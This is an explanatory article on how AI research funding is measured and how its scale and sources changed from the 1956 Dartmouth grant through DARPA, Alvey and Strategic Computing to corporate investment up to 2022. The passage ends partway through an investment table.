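# The Size and Allocation of AI Research Funding, Compared with Earlier Scientific Investment

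## How AI funding is counted and compared across decades

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do tasks that people need intelligence for, such as understanding language, recognizing images or proving theorems. Governments, companies, investors and wealthy individuals have paid for AI research since the 1950s. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, funded by a $7,500 grant. Seventy years later, the companies building AI spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A small part of the money goes to long-term risk work, which includes doing research, developing policy and training people to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

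Journalists, companies and analysts use "AI investment" for at least five different things, so the totals depend on what they count. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion for 2025. That figure adds up deals in which investors and companies buy into AI firms. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that $581 billion will go into AI in the United States in 2026, counting buildings, chips and other equipment. The two figures are nearly equal by coincidence, since they cover different kinds of investment in different places and years.

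### Five sums that share a name

Research and development (R&D) spending comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "research funding". It covers finding things out and building new systems, but not running or selling existing ones. It also excludes the up-front price of a data center, which companies book separately. R&D spending is the hardest sum to find. Large technology companies publish one R&D total that combines AI with work on phones, maps and office software, and young AI companies publish even less. Outsiders can estimate some of the spending on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, split almost evenly between R&D and inference, which means running finished models for users. The same chips can often do either job, so outsiders who know only the total cannot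 tell how much went to research.

That price counts as capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centers and chips, whatever they are later used for. Most of it comes from the large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, with Oracle in some counts), which own data centers and rent out computing. Capital spending excludes researchers' salaries and includes much that is unrelated to AI, such as new Amazon warehouses.

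Goldman Sachs tried to correct for this. Analysts expected the large American cloud companies to spend $794 billion in 2026. The bank's economists subtracted what those companies had spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then added spending by other listed companies, the main private AI companies and foreign firms, and reached about $1 trillion worldwide. By this estimate, the usual figure is about $200 billion too low for the world. It is also about $200 billion too high for the United States, because American companies build in other countries too. The estimate depends heavily on the 2022 baseline, and the bank concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify. Two cross-checks, one based on the profits of companies that supply the build-out and one on government and trade statistics, gave similar totals.

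The research group Epoch AI uses national statistics to help estimate AI spending. It adds up Census Bureau figures for data center construction, its own estimate of spending on networking equipment, and American businesses' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. This method has a weakness similar to that of the Goldman Sachs method. It counts any unusual rise in ordinary office computing as AI spending, and it misses some AI spending when a company cuts its other computer purchases to pay for AI.

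Private investment and corporate investment measure money spent to buy all or part of an AI company. The AI Index takes both series from the deal database of Quid, a data firm. Private investment covers private financing rounds, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Corporate investment includes those rounds plus mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes (less than half of a company's shares) and public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the general public.

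Mergers and acquisitions made up $214.4 billion of corporate AI investment in 2025, but the price of an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners. When OpenAI bought the hardware startup IO for $6.5 billion, corporate investment rose by that amount whether or not anyone did more research. Private investment is a better guide to research funding because most of the money goes to the company itself, though the company may spend it on advertising or rent. Even the private investment category with "research" in its name, worth $143.2 billion in 2025, combines research with infrastructure, models and governance, and Stanford HAI cautions against reading it as a precise measure of any one of them.

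The statistics site Our World in Data republishes the series. Its *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) says the figures omit companies' internal R&D, their capital spending and all public money, and exclude publicly traded companies. The series would not change if Google doubled its AI laboratory's budget out of its own profits. The site concludes that the series underestimates worldwide spending on AI. It also warns that a single large deal can sharply raise a year's total. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 equaled more than a tenth of that year's private investment.

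Omitting public money distorts comparisons between countries most. China's government guidance funds are state-initiated investment funds that seek financial returns and also serve state priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and it records $131.8 billion of private investment in China from 2013 to 2025. The periods differ, but counting only private investment could easily miss more than half of the money.

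The fifth sum is government contracts and grants. A grant typically pays for research, while a contract buys a product or service. American agencies also use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many of the normal purchasing rules. Counting any of these means searching award records for mentions of AI, then deciding how much of each award to include. In the AI Index's policy chapter, Stanford HAI counts American money once an agency has obligated it (legally committed it), and only from the point at which AI first appears in the award. European records often give only the maximum a contract could reach and do not list grants systematically, so the AI Index reports the two regions separately. The count excludes salaries in governments' own laboratories.

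### How totals get inflated

The potential value of government contracts can far exceed the money committed under them. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 American federal contracts, dated from September 2023 to March 2026, whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under them. If agencies used every option and placed every possible order, the total would be $91.8 billion, nearly thirteen times as much. Either figure could be reported as "federal AI contracts", but only the smaller one is money the government had committed, and it covers two and a half years.

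Company announcements need the same care. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centers by 2029. Spread over the five calendar years from 2025, that is $20 billion to $100 billion a year. Adding the full $500 billion to one year's capital spending would combine what the companies hope to spend over five years with what was actually spent in one. Pledges also overlap with reported spending. Google announced $40 billion for data centers and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027, and the cost will appear in its yearly capital spending as it builds them, so adding the pledge to those figures would count the same money twice.

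People also mistake a company's valuation for funding. The 2025 timeline in the Stanford HAI report has two entries headed "$300B", both about OpenAI, and neither amount changed hands that year. One is the valuation at which the company raised $40 billion. The other is a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027.

A company's valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, so the new investors received about 7 percent of the company. The remaining $170 billion is an estimate of what everyone else's shares would sell for at the same price. Nobody paid that amount, so Anthropic cannot spend it on research.

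Double counting is harder to spot, because each figure may be correct. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on that chip maker's chips. Private investment and capital spending each rise by $10 billion. Someone who adds the two reports $20 billion of AI investment, although the developer bought only $10 billion worth of chips. The chip maker gets its cash back as sales revenue, minus the cost of making the chips, and no outside investor has put in any money.

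Renting can also cause double counting, even without a circular deal. AI developers mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, which record the chips as capital spending. The developers then record part of the rent as R&D, although the rent goes toward paying for those same chips. Under a long lease, the owner and the tenant can both count the same equipment as capital spending. Goldman Sachs removed such leases from its estimate where it could, but says some double counting may remain because certain companies do not report them separately.

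It is safest to count AI funding either by source or by use, because both counts cover the same dollars and adding them together would count the money twice. A count by source includes investors' payments, companies' own revenue and public funds, while a count by use includes salaries, computing and equipment.

### Restating old sums in today's money

A dollar bought far more in 1965 than it does now, and the United States was much poorer then, so comparing funding across decades requires separate corrections for inflation and national income.

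The first uses the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of what households typically buy, such as food, housing and clothing. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives the formula along with the official yearly values:

Value today = old sum × (CPI today ÷ CPI in the old year)

The second uses gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Divide the old sum by the GDP of its own year to get its share, then take the same share of today's GDP:

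Value today = (old sum ÷ GDP in the old year) × GDP today

If a hypothetical laboratory spent $10 million in 1965, that would equal about $102 million in 2025 after adjusting for consumer prices, because the CPI rose by a factor of 10.2, from an average of 31.5 to 321.9. Scaled by American GDP, the same spending would equal about $414 million, because GDP rose by a factor of 41.4, from $742.3 billion to $30,762 billion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product*. Using the July 2026 CPI of 333.9, as listed by US Inflation Calculator, raises the price-adjusted figure only to $106 million.

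The same 1965 budget is therefore equivalent to roughly $100 million in 2025 if adjusted for consumer prices, or roughly $400 million if adjusted for the size of the economy. The second figure is about four times the first because the American economy, after allowing for consumer prices, was about four times as large in 2025 as in 1965. There were more people, and each produced more. The gap is wider for earlier years, as the official series show for $10 million spent in various years.

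| Year of spending | $10 million in 2025 terms, by consumer prices | $10 million in 2025 terms, by share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | $183 million | $1,371 million |
| 1956 | $118 million | $685 million |
| 1965 | $102 million | $414 million |
| 1985 | $30 million | $71 million |
| 2000 | $19 million | $30 million |
| 2013 | $14 million | $18 million |

For sums from the past decade the choice of method hardly matters. For the Manhattan Project or Apollo it can change the conclusion.

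Conversion by prices is useful for estimating what else the money could have bought, while conversion by share of GDP measures how much of the nation's output went into the research. In 1965 the hypothetical laboratory's budget was about $13 of every $1 million that the United States produced. The same share of GDP in 2025 would be $414 million.

*Explaining the Measures of Worth*, by the economic historians Officer and Williamson, converts the Empire State Building's 1931 cost of $41 million into 2011 dollars. The result is $606 million by consumer prices and $8.09 billion by share of GDP. The paper recommends the larger figure for judging how important the building was relative to other projects of its day. Share of GDP gives implausible results for small purchases, such as $15.20 for a loaf of bread that cost 7.7 cents in 1931. MeasuringWorth's *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value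 of a U.S. Dollar Amount* treats it as the only sensible measure for the cost of the American Civil War, which was large enough to affect the output of the whole country.

Neither a price index nor a share of GDP suits research budgets well. Much of a laboratory's money goes on salaries, which have risen faster than prices, so adjusting an old grant for prices understates how many scientists it could employ. Officer and Williamson also offer a conversion by wages, which values the Empire State Building at $2.15 billion, between the price and GDP-share results. For business and government projects, they prefer the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, to the CPI. The deflator would put the building at $507 million, a modest change compared with the gap between either price index result and the GDP-share result.

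Neither method shows how much computing the money bought. Our World in Data adjusts the AI Index series by the CPI because no price index for AI goods exists, and notes that some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper. Its adjusted figures therefore show what else investors could have bought with the money, rather than how much hardware or software they got.

For programs that ran for many years, each year's spending needs its own conversion factor, because a dollar from 1965 becomes $41 by share of GDP, while a dollar from 1969 becomes only $30. Dividing a decade of costs by a single year's GDP produces a percentage about ten times too large to compare with yearly figures. Spending and GDP also have to cover the same region. Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at 1.8 percent of GDP for the United States and 0.9 percent for the world. Dividing the worldwide total of $1 trillion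 by American GDP would give about 3 percent, which is higher than either share.

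## 1956 to 2011: governments pay for AI research

In September 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research on thinking machines. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM signed the proposal with him. The foundation's officers had doubts but granted $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, the money went mainly to the academics' salaries and expenses, while companies paid their own researchers. The grant is equivalent to about $89,000 in 2025 when adjusted for consumer prices, or about $514,000 when measured as the same share of GDP.

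Charity and company salaries therefore funded the first AI research, but neither supported much further work. IBM took McCarthy into its laboratories after the workshop and continued some work on checkers and chess, but around 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI. The armed forces had more money. They supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development funding in the 1950s, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, and few other sponsors could afford computers.

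The Air Force paid for almost all the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote it with a programmer at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, and ran it on a computer the Air Force had bought. Simon worked at a new business school in Pittsburgh, where the Air Force, the Navy and the Ford Foundation were paying for research into the mathematics of management. These funders wanted better ways of making decisions, and a program that imitated human problem solving suited that purpose. The Navy also funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons, the most important of the early neural networks.

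These were small efforts. McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory there. Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they helped supervise six graduate students the laboratory had promised to support.

### ARPA changes the scale

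In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research, and it soon began funding AI on a much larger scale than earlier sponsors had. The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972 when "Defense" was added to its name, provided most American AI funding from the 1960s through the 1990s. It often funded AI through larger programs. Project MAC at MIT, which worked mainly on letting many people share one computer, had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. Each year's AI share was about a hundred times the whole Dartmouth grant. If spent in 1965, one year's share would equal about $8 million in 2025 by consumer prices, or $32 million by share of GDP.

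Most of the money went to MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. It chose recipients without formal competition and did not hold them to specific results. Newell later described the attitude at Carnegie: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with." The remark appears in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, came from a military contractor and had earlier taught at MIT. He funded MIT generously, later returned there to run Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA for a second term.

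Concentrating public money at a few universities leaves less for the others and lets a few professors decide which ideas get funded. Roland and Shiman describe both objections, along with the potential conflicts of interest, but found little resentment even among computer scientists outside the favored group. Computers were so expensive in the 1960s that spreading the money thinly might have left every university without a useful machine. The office also had striking successes, including computer networks, graphics and time-sharing. These were mostly in computing at large, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI itself would have done better with more competition.

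Licklider told his superiors that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow a battle and issue orders. SRI's job was to develop machines that could gather and transmit information in a hostile environment. It built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned its own route through a few rooms and pushed boxes. The work ran from 1966 to 1972 and produced A*, a method for finding the shortest path between two points. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) calls A* a milestone in the history of AI. NASA helped to start DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, because the agency expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets.

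The researchers mostly wanted to understand intelligence, and for about a decade it hardly mattered that their sponsor had different aims. Haigh describes the founders as having diverted "a few buckets of money" from a flood of Cold War spending. AI funding was small compared with spending on the air defense network and missile guidance systems of the same years. But because the field depended on one sponsor's goodwill, it had little other funding to fall back on if that sponsor changed its mind.

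### ALPAC, Mansfield and Lighthill

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess its progress. The panel's 1966 report was harshly critical, and American funding for machine translation research largely ended.

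The next setback for AI funding came from a broader dispute over the military's hold on university science, to which many Americans objected during the Vietnam War. The Mansfield Amendment, which Senator Mike Mansfield attached to a defense bill that became law in November 1969, limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Congress dropped the restriction the following year, but officials kept the procedures they had adopted under it. Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1969, recalled that the amendment created a great deal of paperwork and forced the office to include more development work so that it could defend the whole budget. Roberts also gave AI its own budget line, which made the spending easier for outsiders to see and question.

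In Britain the challenge was aimed specifically at AI. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the field, and his report appeared in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He objected to the ambitious work in between, especially robotics, whose researchers hoped to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He thought real benefits were at least 25 years away. Lighthill was not an expert in AI, and according to Haigh, the council commissioned him to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. The report is therefore weak evidence about the state of the science, but useful evidence of how the council wanted to spend its budget.

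American officials read it too. The Defense Department set up its own panel, which included some leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA moved money out of robotics. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted every proposal to state what was new, how success would be measured and when the results were due. He recalled AI researchers telling him that his job was to get the money to good people and ask no questions. He refused, and cut speech research sharply.

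DARPA's speech program shows how hard it was to judge AI research on a funder's timetable. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to build a system that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have beaten them, but nobody had settled in advance how to run the tests. DARPA's managers could not agree on whether the program had succeeded, and they ended it without the planned second phase. Two of its graduate students, James and Janet Baker, had meanwhile tried a purely statistical approach, in which the computer learned which words tend to follow one another and used no rules of grammar. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company began selling its continuous dictation software for personal computers. That was more than twenty years after the public funding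 had stopped, although IBM had continued the research in between and DARPA had resumed its support in 1984.

### Did funding collapse in the 1970s?

Haigh found no evidence that the field shrank between 1974 and 1980, the years popular histories often call the first "AI winter", when disappointed governments are said to have withdrawn. Membership of SIGART, the main American professional group for AI and a section of the Association for Computing Machinery, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 1,241. By the middle of 1978 it had reached 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the decade.

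Haigh suspects that the AI winter is a memory of the elite laboratories. They had received the handshake contracts, so they felt the change most, and their members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is partly persuasive, but membership figures don't measure funding, because people can join a society without having a grant. If membership grew while funding stayed the same, there would have been less money for each member.

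The budget records suggest that funding tightened rather than collapsed. According to the National Research Council, DARPA's AI money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much" after 1969, although the agency increasingly demanded reports and tangible results. Roland and Shiman found that the computing office's total budget stayed flat under Heilmeier, when inflation was high, and that DARPA's whole budget fell in constant dollars between 1970 and 1976. The computing office put about 60 percent of its money into basic research at the start of the 1970s. The proportions roughly reversed in the second half of the decade, and the basic share was 42 percent in 1980. American AI researchers could still find money for practical projects, but had much more trouble getting it to work undisturbed on hard problems.

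Britain did have an AI winter, though people often wrongly assume that every country did. A note introducing the archived *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade. According to a review in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, by the early 1980s Britain had very few scientists, and probably only one university department, able to do AI research and development.

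Other parts of computing were less vulnerable to changes in federal funding. The federal share of spending on American computer research fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to half in 1965, a quarter in the mid-1970s and 15 percent by 1979, because the computer industry had grown large enough to pay for its own research. AI research had produced almost nothing that companies could sell, so they had little reason to take over its funding from the government.

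### Japan starts a race

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry gave governments a new reason to spend when it began the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build machines that would reason from stored knowledge instead of only calculating. The machines used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions, and they divided the work among many processors, with 512 in the largest finished machine. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives a cost of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.5 million, and puts the number of young engineers at about 100.

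That dollar figure assumes 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the project ended. A dollar bought nearly twice as many yen in 1982, so the early years looked cheaper to Americans at the time. Even at the later rate, the project cost only about $38 million a year. It affected other governments more than its budget would suggest, partly because they did not know how much Japan was spending. Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, shows that a member of the House of Lords asked for the amount in April 1983. The minister, Lord Trefgarne, had no reliable figures beyond those already in a committee's report and was sure only that the sum was "fairly substantial".

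Trefgarne was announcing Britain's reply, the Alvey programme, a five-year plan for joint research by companies, universities and government laboratories. The government wanted products that British firms could sell against foreign competition. The programme would cost £350 million, with £300 million for research in industry and £50 million for research in universities. The committee behind the plan had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of some company projects. Ministers thought that firms with so little of their own money at stake would do research for its own sake, so they set the rate at 50 percent for all company projects. That brought the public share down to about £200 million, which three departments were to find from their existing budgets.

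Little of this money was for AI. The planners avoided the term, which Lighthill had tainted, and called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Georghiou, who helped to evaluate the program, calls this possibly one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever coined in *To every thing there is a season* (2018). *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994) reproduces the official evaluation's breakdown of £176.4 million of government money by subject. Knowledge-based systems received £20.0 million, or 11 percent, while chip technology and design received £64.9 million. The electronics and defense firm GEC alone received £22.9 million, more than the whole AI program.

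The AI share would have been even smaller if the large firms had prepared their proposals faster. Alvey's managers would lose any money they did not spend, and the AI researchers had good proposals ready while GEC was still promising to be ready in a year, so the managers moved some of the chip money to AI. The AI work strengthened the university centers and increased the number of academics in the field. Erik Arnold, who evaluated this part of the programme, judged it a big success in reviving AI in Britain. But few firms were willing or able to use the research, and the university participants were particularly critical of their industrial partners.

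### Strategic Computing

The American program, Strategic Computing, was larger than both. DARPA announced it in 1983, with $1 billion to spend over ten years. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready to advance quickly, and that funding them together could produce machine intelligence. He also wanted to raise research budgets, which had stagnated in the 1970s. The Reagan administration was increasing defense spending, and Congress was alarmed about Japan. Roland and Shiman think the combination of these factors and Kahn's partnership with DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, shaped the program.

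Kahn wanted to build up the technology and see what uses it allowed, but Cooper disagreed because he knew that Congress would ask what the military was getting. The final plan was to build a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. About 60 percent of the money was to go to industry, a much higher share than in DARPA's earlier AI programs.

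Strategic Computing greatly increased federal funding for AI research. The National Research Council reproduces funding figures for 1984 to 1988 with and without the program, and the difference between them is the program's contribution.

| Year | Basic research ($ million) | Applied research outside Strategic Computing ($ million) | Strategic Computing ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Applied share of total |
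|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 31.0 | 63.0 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 54.5 | 116.0 | 252.0 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 257.0 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 115.0 | 274.0 | 69% |

Federal funding rose more than two and a half times in four years. The 1988 total equals about $745 million in 2025 by consumer prices, or $1.6 billion by share of GDP. It was about $52 of every $1 million the American economy produced. DARPA supplied 68 percent of the total, or $187 million in 1988 dollars, so the field depended on one agency, as it had in the 1960s.

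Budget officials classed all of Strategic Computing as applied research, which may overstate the applied share. The program funded some university work that could have been classed as either basic or applied, and it also covered chips and computer design, which a strict count of AI might leave out. Even without the program, though, the applied share rises from 22 to 46 percent. Basic research nearly doubled, but almost all of that growth came before 1987. DARPA's basic AI research then fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, and civilian agencies made up the difference.

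### The expert-systems boom and its end

Private money followed, and most of it went into expert systems. An expert system is a program that contains a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules for what to conclude when certain conditions hold. Its inference engine finds the rules that apply to a case and chains them together to reach an answer. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, kept the rules separate from the engine, so anyone could replace the medical rules with rules about another subject. Companies sold engines without rules, called "shells", to businesses that wanted to preserve what their most skilled employees knew. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed.

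Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called expert systems "the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research". They grew directly out of public spending. NASA and then ARPA had funded DENDRAL, the ancestor of the Stanford systems, and Strategic Computing attracted venture capital and a great deal of industry investment. Several new firms built LISP machines, very expensive computers designed to run LISP, the programming language AI researchers preferred.

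General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that few customers needed a LISP machine, and the LISP machine industry collapsed. At about the same time, expert systems proved brittle, as McCarthy had argued they would. They contained no knowledge beyond their rules, so someone had to keep rewriting them, because even a small change in a company's products or practices could make one obsolete. Contractors on Strategic Computing also had trouble meeting their public milestones, which added to the doubts. Historians agree on this "AI winter", and Haigh accepts it as the real one.

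A review cited by the National Research Council estimated in 1997 that more than 12,000 expert systems were still in use and that their North American market was worth about $250 million, or 70 percent of all commercial AI. This puts the whole commercial market at about $360 million a year, which was too small to have replaced DARPA's funding.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

Strategic Computing was also in trouble by then. Congress cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget at the end of 1985. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) recounts that a deficit-reduction law then forced further cuts across the Pentagon, and that President Reagan deepened the cuts to other programs by exempting missile defense. The program's leaders kept changing, and each had a different idea of its purpose. By 1990, DARPA's plans no longer included the program's AI goals. Spending continued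 until 1993 and totaled $1,000,417,775.68, according to figures Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. That total is probably about right, because although secret programs also moved money in and out of the budget, a former DARPA official estimated that the two flows roughly canceled out.

Work on the self-driving vehicle began in 1984 under a 42-month, $10.6 million contract. In 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on its own, and over the following year it finished about three-quarters of its test runs at speeds of up to 5 kilometers an hour. DARPA canceled the project in 1988. The pilot's assistant combined five expert systems. When the engineers first connected them, each followed its own strategy, and the pilot got conflicting advice. The team found a way to coordinate them, but other gaps in the technology remained, and no working assistant reached a combat aircraft.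 The Navy had more success and put two expert systems for planning and analysis into use.

The underlying research was just as uneven. The central hope was a general-purpose expert system that could serve all three projects, but nobody built one. Computer vision fell far short of its targets, while speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded theirs. The program also showed that computers with very many processors could work, although they were hard to write software for and their best-known maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

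Supporters have a stronger claim in DART, a planning system that came out of this work. The military used it during the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991 to schedule the movement of troops and supplies. A former director of the agency reportedly said that it "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". That may be true, but it is one official's opinion of the agency's own spending, with no published calculation to support it. Roland and Shiman concluded that the program used its money about as effectively as any government research program, and more so than most, but failed to deliver what it had promised. They also complained that Congress never asked for an accounting.

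Their explanation is that the plan treated research like engineering. A manager can schedule a moon rocket once the components exist or are within reach. Strategic Computing set dates for components that nobody had invented and made each project depend on the others. The criticism is fair, although Cooper was probably right that Congress would not have paid for a looser plan.

The United States spent more than twice as much a year on its response to Japan's Fifth Generation project as Japan spent on the project itself. Part of the gap reflects the wider range of the American program, but the fear of falling behind Japan also increased American spending.

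### Leaner years, 1990 to 2011

All three programs had ended by 1993, and nothing similar replaced them. In Britain, a government-appointed committee asked for a combined $1.5 billion from the state and industry to follow Alvey, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. No program of that size appeared, even though Alvey's planners had designed its AI part to run for ten years. Tech Monitor reported on one British scheme that did go ahead, a £13 million effort to bring AI techniques into industry by the end of 1996, with £3.7 million from the trade department.

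American totals become harder to follow after 1988, because DARPA spread its AI money across programs with other names. The National Research Council reports that the agency's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. It also reports that an applied program called Intelligent Systems and Software had about $60 million in 1995. Together, the two budgets come to roughly half of what DARPA spent on AI in 1988, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is only rough, because both budgets covered other work too and DARPA also funded AI through other programs, such as one for combining military databases.

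The US government remained interested in computing, but officials no longer justified faster computers by the promise of machine intelligence. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing, $149 million more than the year before, mostly to tackle large scientific problems such as weather prediction. Some of the managers and technology came from Strategic Computing.

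AI research went on more quietly in this period. DARPA pulled back from grand systems to concentrate on separate technologies such as planning, speech and machine learning, according to Brachman and colleagues, who all worked on its programs. Companies built the results into ordinary products, usually without mentioning AI. The on-screen assistant in Microsoft's Office 97, for example, estimated the probability that a user needed help, using methods that some of its designers had worked on earlier with NASA support. American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though some of the increase came from changes in the rules on patenting algorithms.

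DARPA tried large systems again in 2002, when it launched an initiative on software that could learn and reason. One of its projects, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, brought together more than 20 American research institutions. For self-driving vehicles, DARPA offered prizes instead of picking a contractor. In 2004 it offered $1 million to any team whose car could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert unaided, but none of the 15 finalists got further than nine miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race 18 months later, which a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won. It paid three more prizes in a 2007 contest in city traffic. The prizes totaled $5.5 million, about half the value of the first contract for the Army's vehicle in 1984, even before adjusting for inflation, though this excludes what the teams and their sponsors spent on the cars.

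By this time a few wealthy donors had started to pay for work on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would return with much larger AI programs after 2012. More immediately, companies had begun to want the technology DARPA had funded. The personal assistant project led to Siri, which Apple put on its phones in 2011. Google cofounder Larry Page was in the crowd when Thrun's car won in the desert, and a few years later he persuaded Thrun to start a self-driving car project at Google. Most of the team had taken part in DARPA's races.

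## 2012 to 2022: companies become the main funders

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a yearly contest to name the objects in photographs. The right answer was not among its five best guesses for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Their method, deep learning, adjusts the connections in a network of many layers until its answers match a large set of examples. Training took about a week on two video-game graphics cards, which any university could afford.

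Technology companies could use the university result at once. They already held vast numbers of photographs, voice recordings and search queries, and deep learning improved with more data and computing power. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, had needed people to keep rewriting their rules. Google soon bought the three researchers' company, which had no products, for a reported $44 million. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun of New York University, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford in 2014.

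### Why rising costs favored companies

Universities could not keep up for long with the growth in computing used for AI. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, a rate that amounts to about a million-fold growth in ten years (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*). Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip improvement, implies a doubling every two years, or 32-fold growth in ten. Laboratories had to make up the difference by running more chips for longer, and the cost of training some widely used models passed tens of millions of dollars.

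Companies had advantages besides money. They could employ the full-time engineers needed to divide work across a large cluster of chips and deal with breakdowns, while a university project was often carried out by one doctoral student. Many leading company laboratories also belonged to or partnered with cloud providers, so they got computing free or at a discount. Companies had more reason to pay for very large experiments, too, because a small improvement on a familiar task can earn them a lot of money even if it teaches scientists little.

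### The 2021 peak

According to Stanford HAI, worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $53.7 billion in 2017 and $103.3 billion in 2019. It peaked at $360.7 billion in 2021, then fell to $253.3 billion in 2022. These totals include the price of buying whole companies, which especially distorts the figures for the last three years.

| Year | Private investment ($ billion) | Mergers and acquisitions ($ billion) | Minority stakes and public offerings ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
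|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73.8 | 39.8 | 108.3 | 221.9 |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 175.4 | 40.0 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 121.4 | 18.9 | 253.3 |

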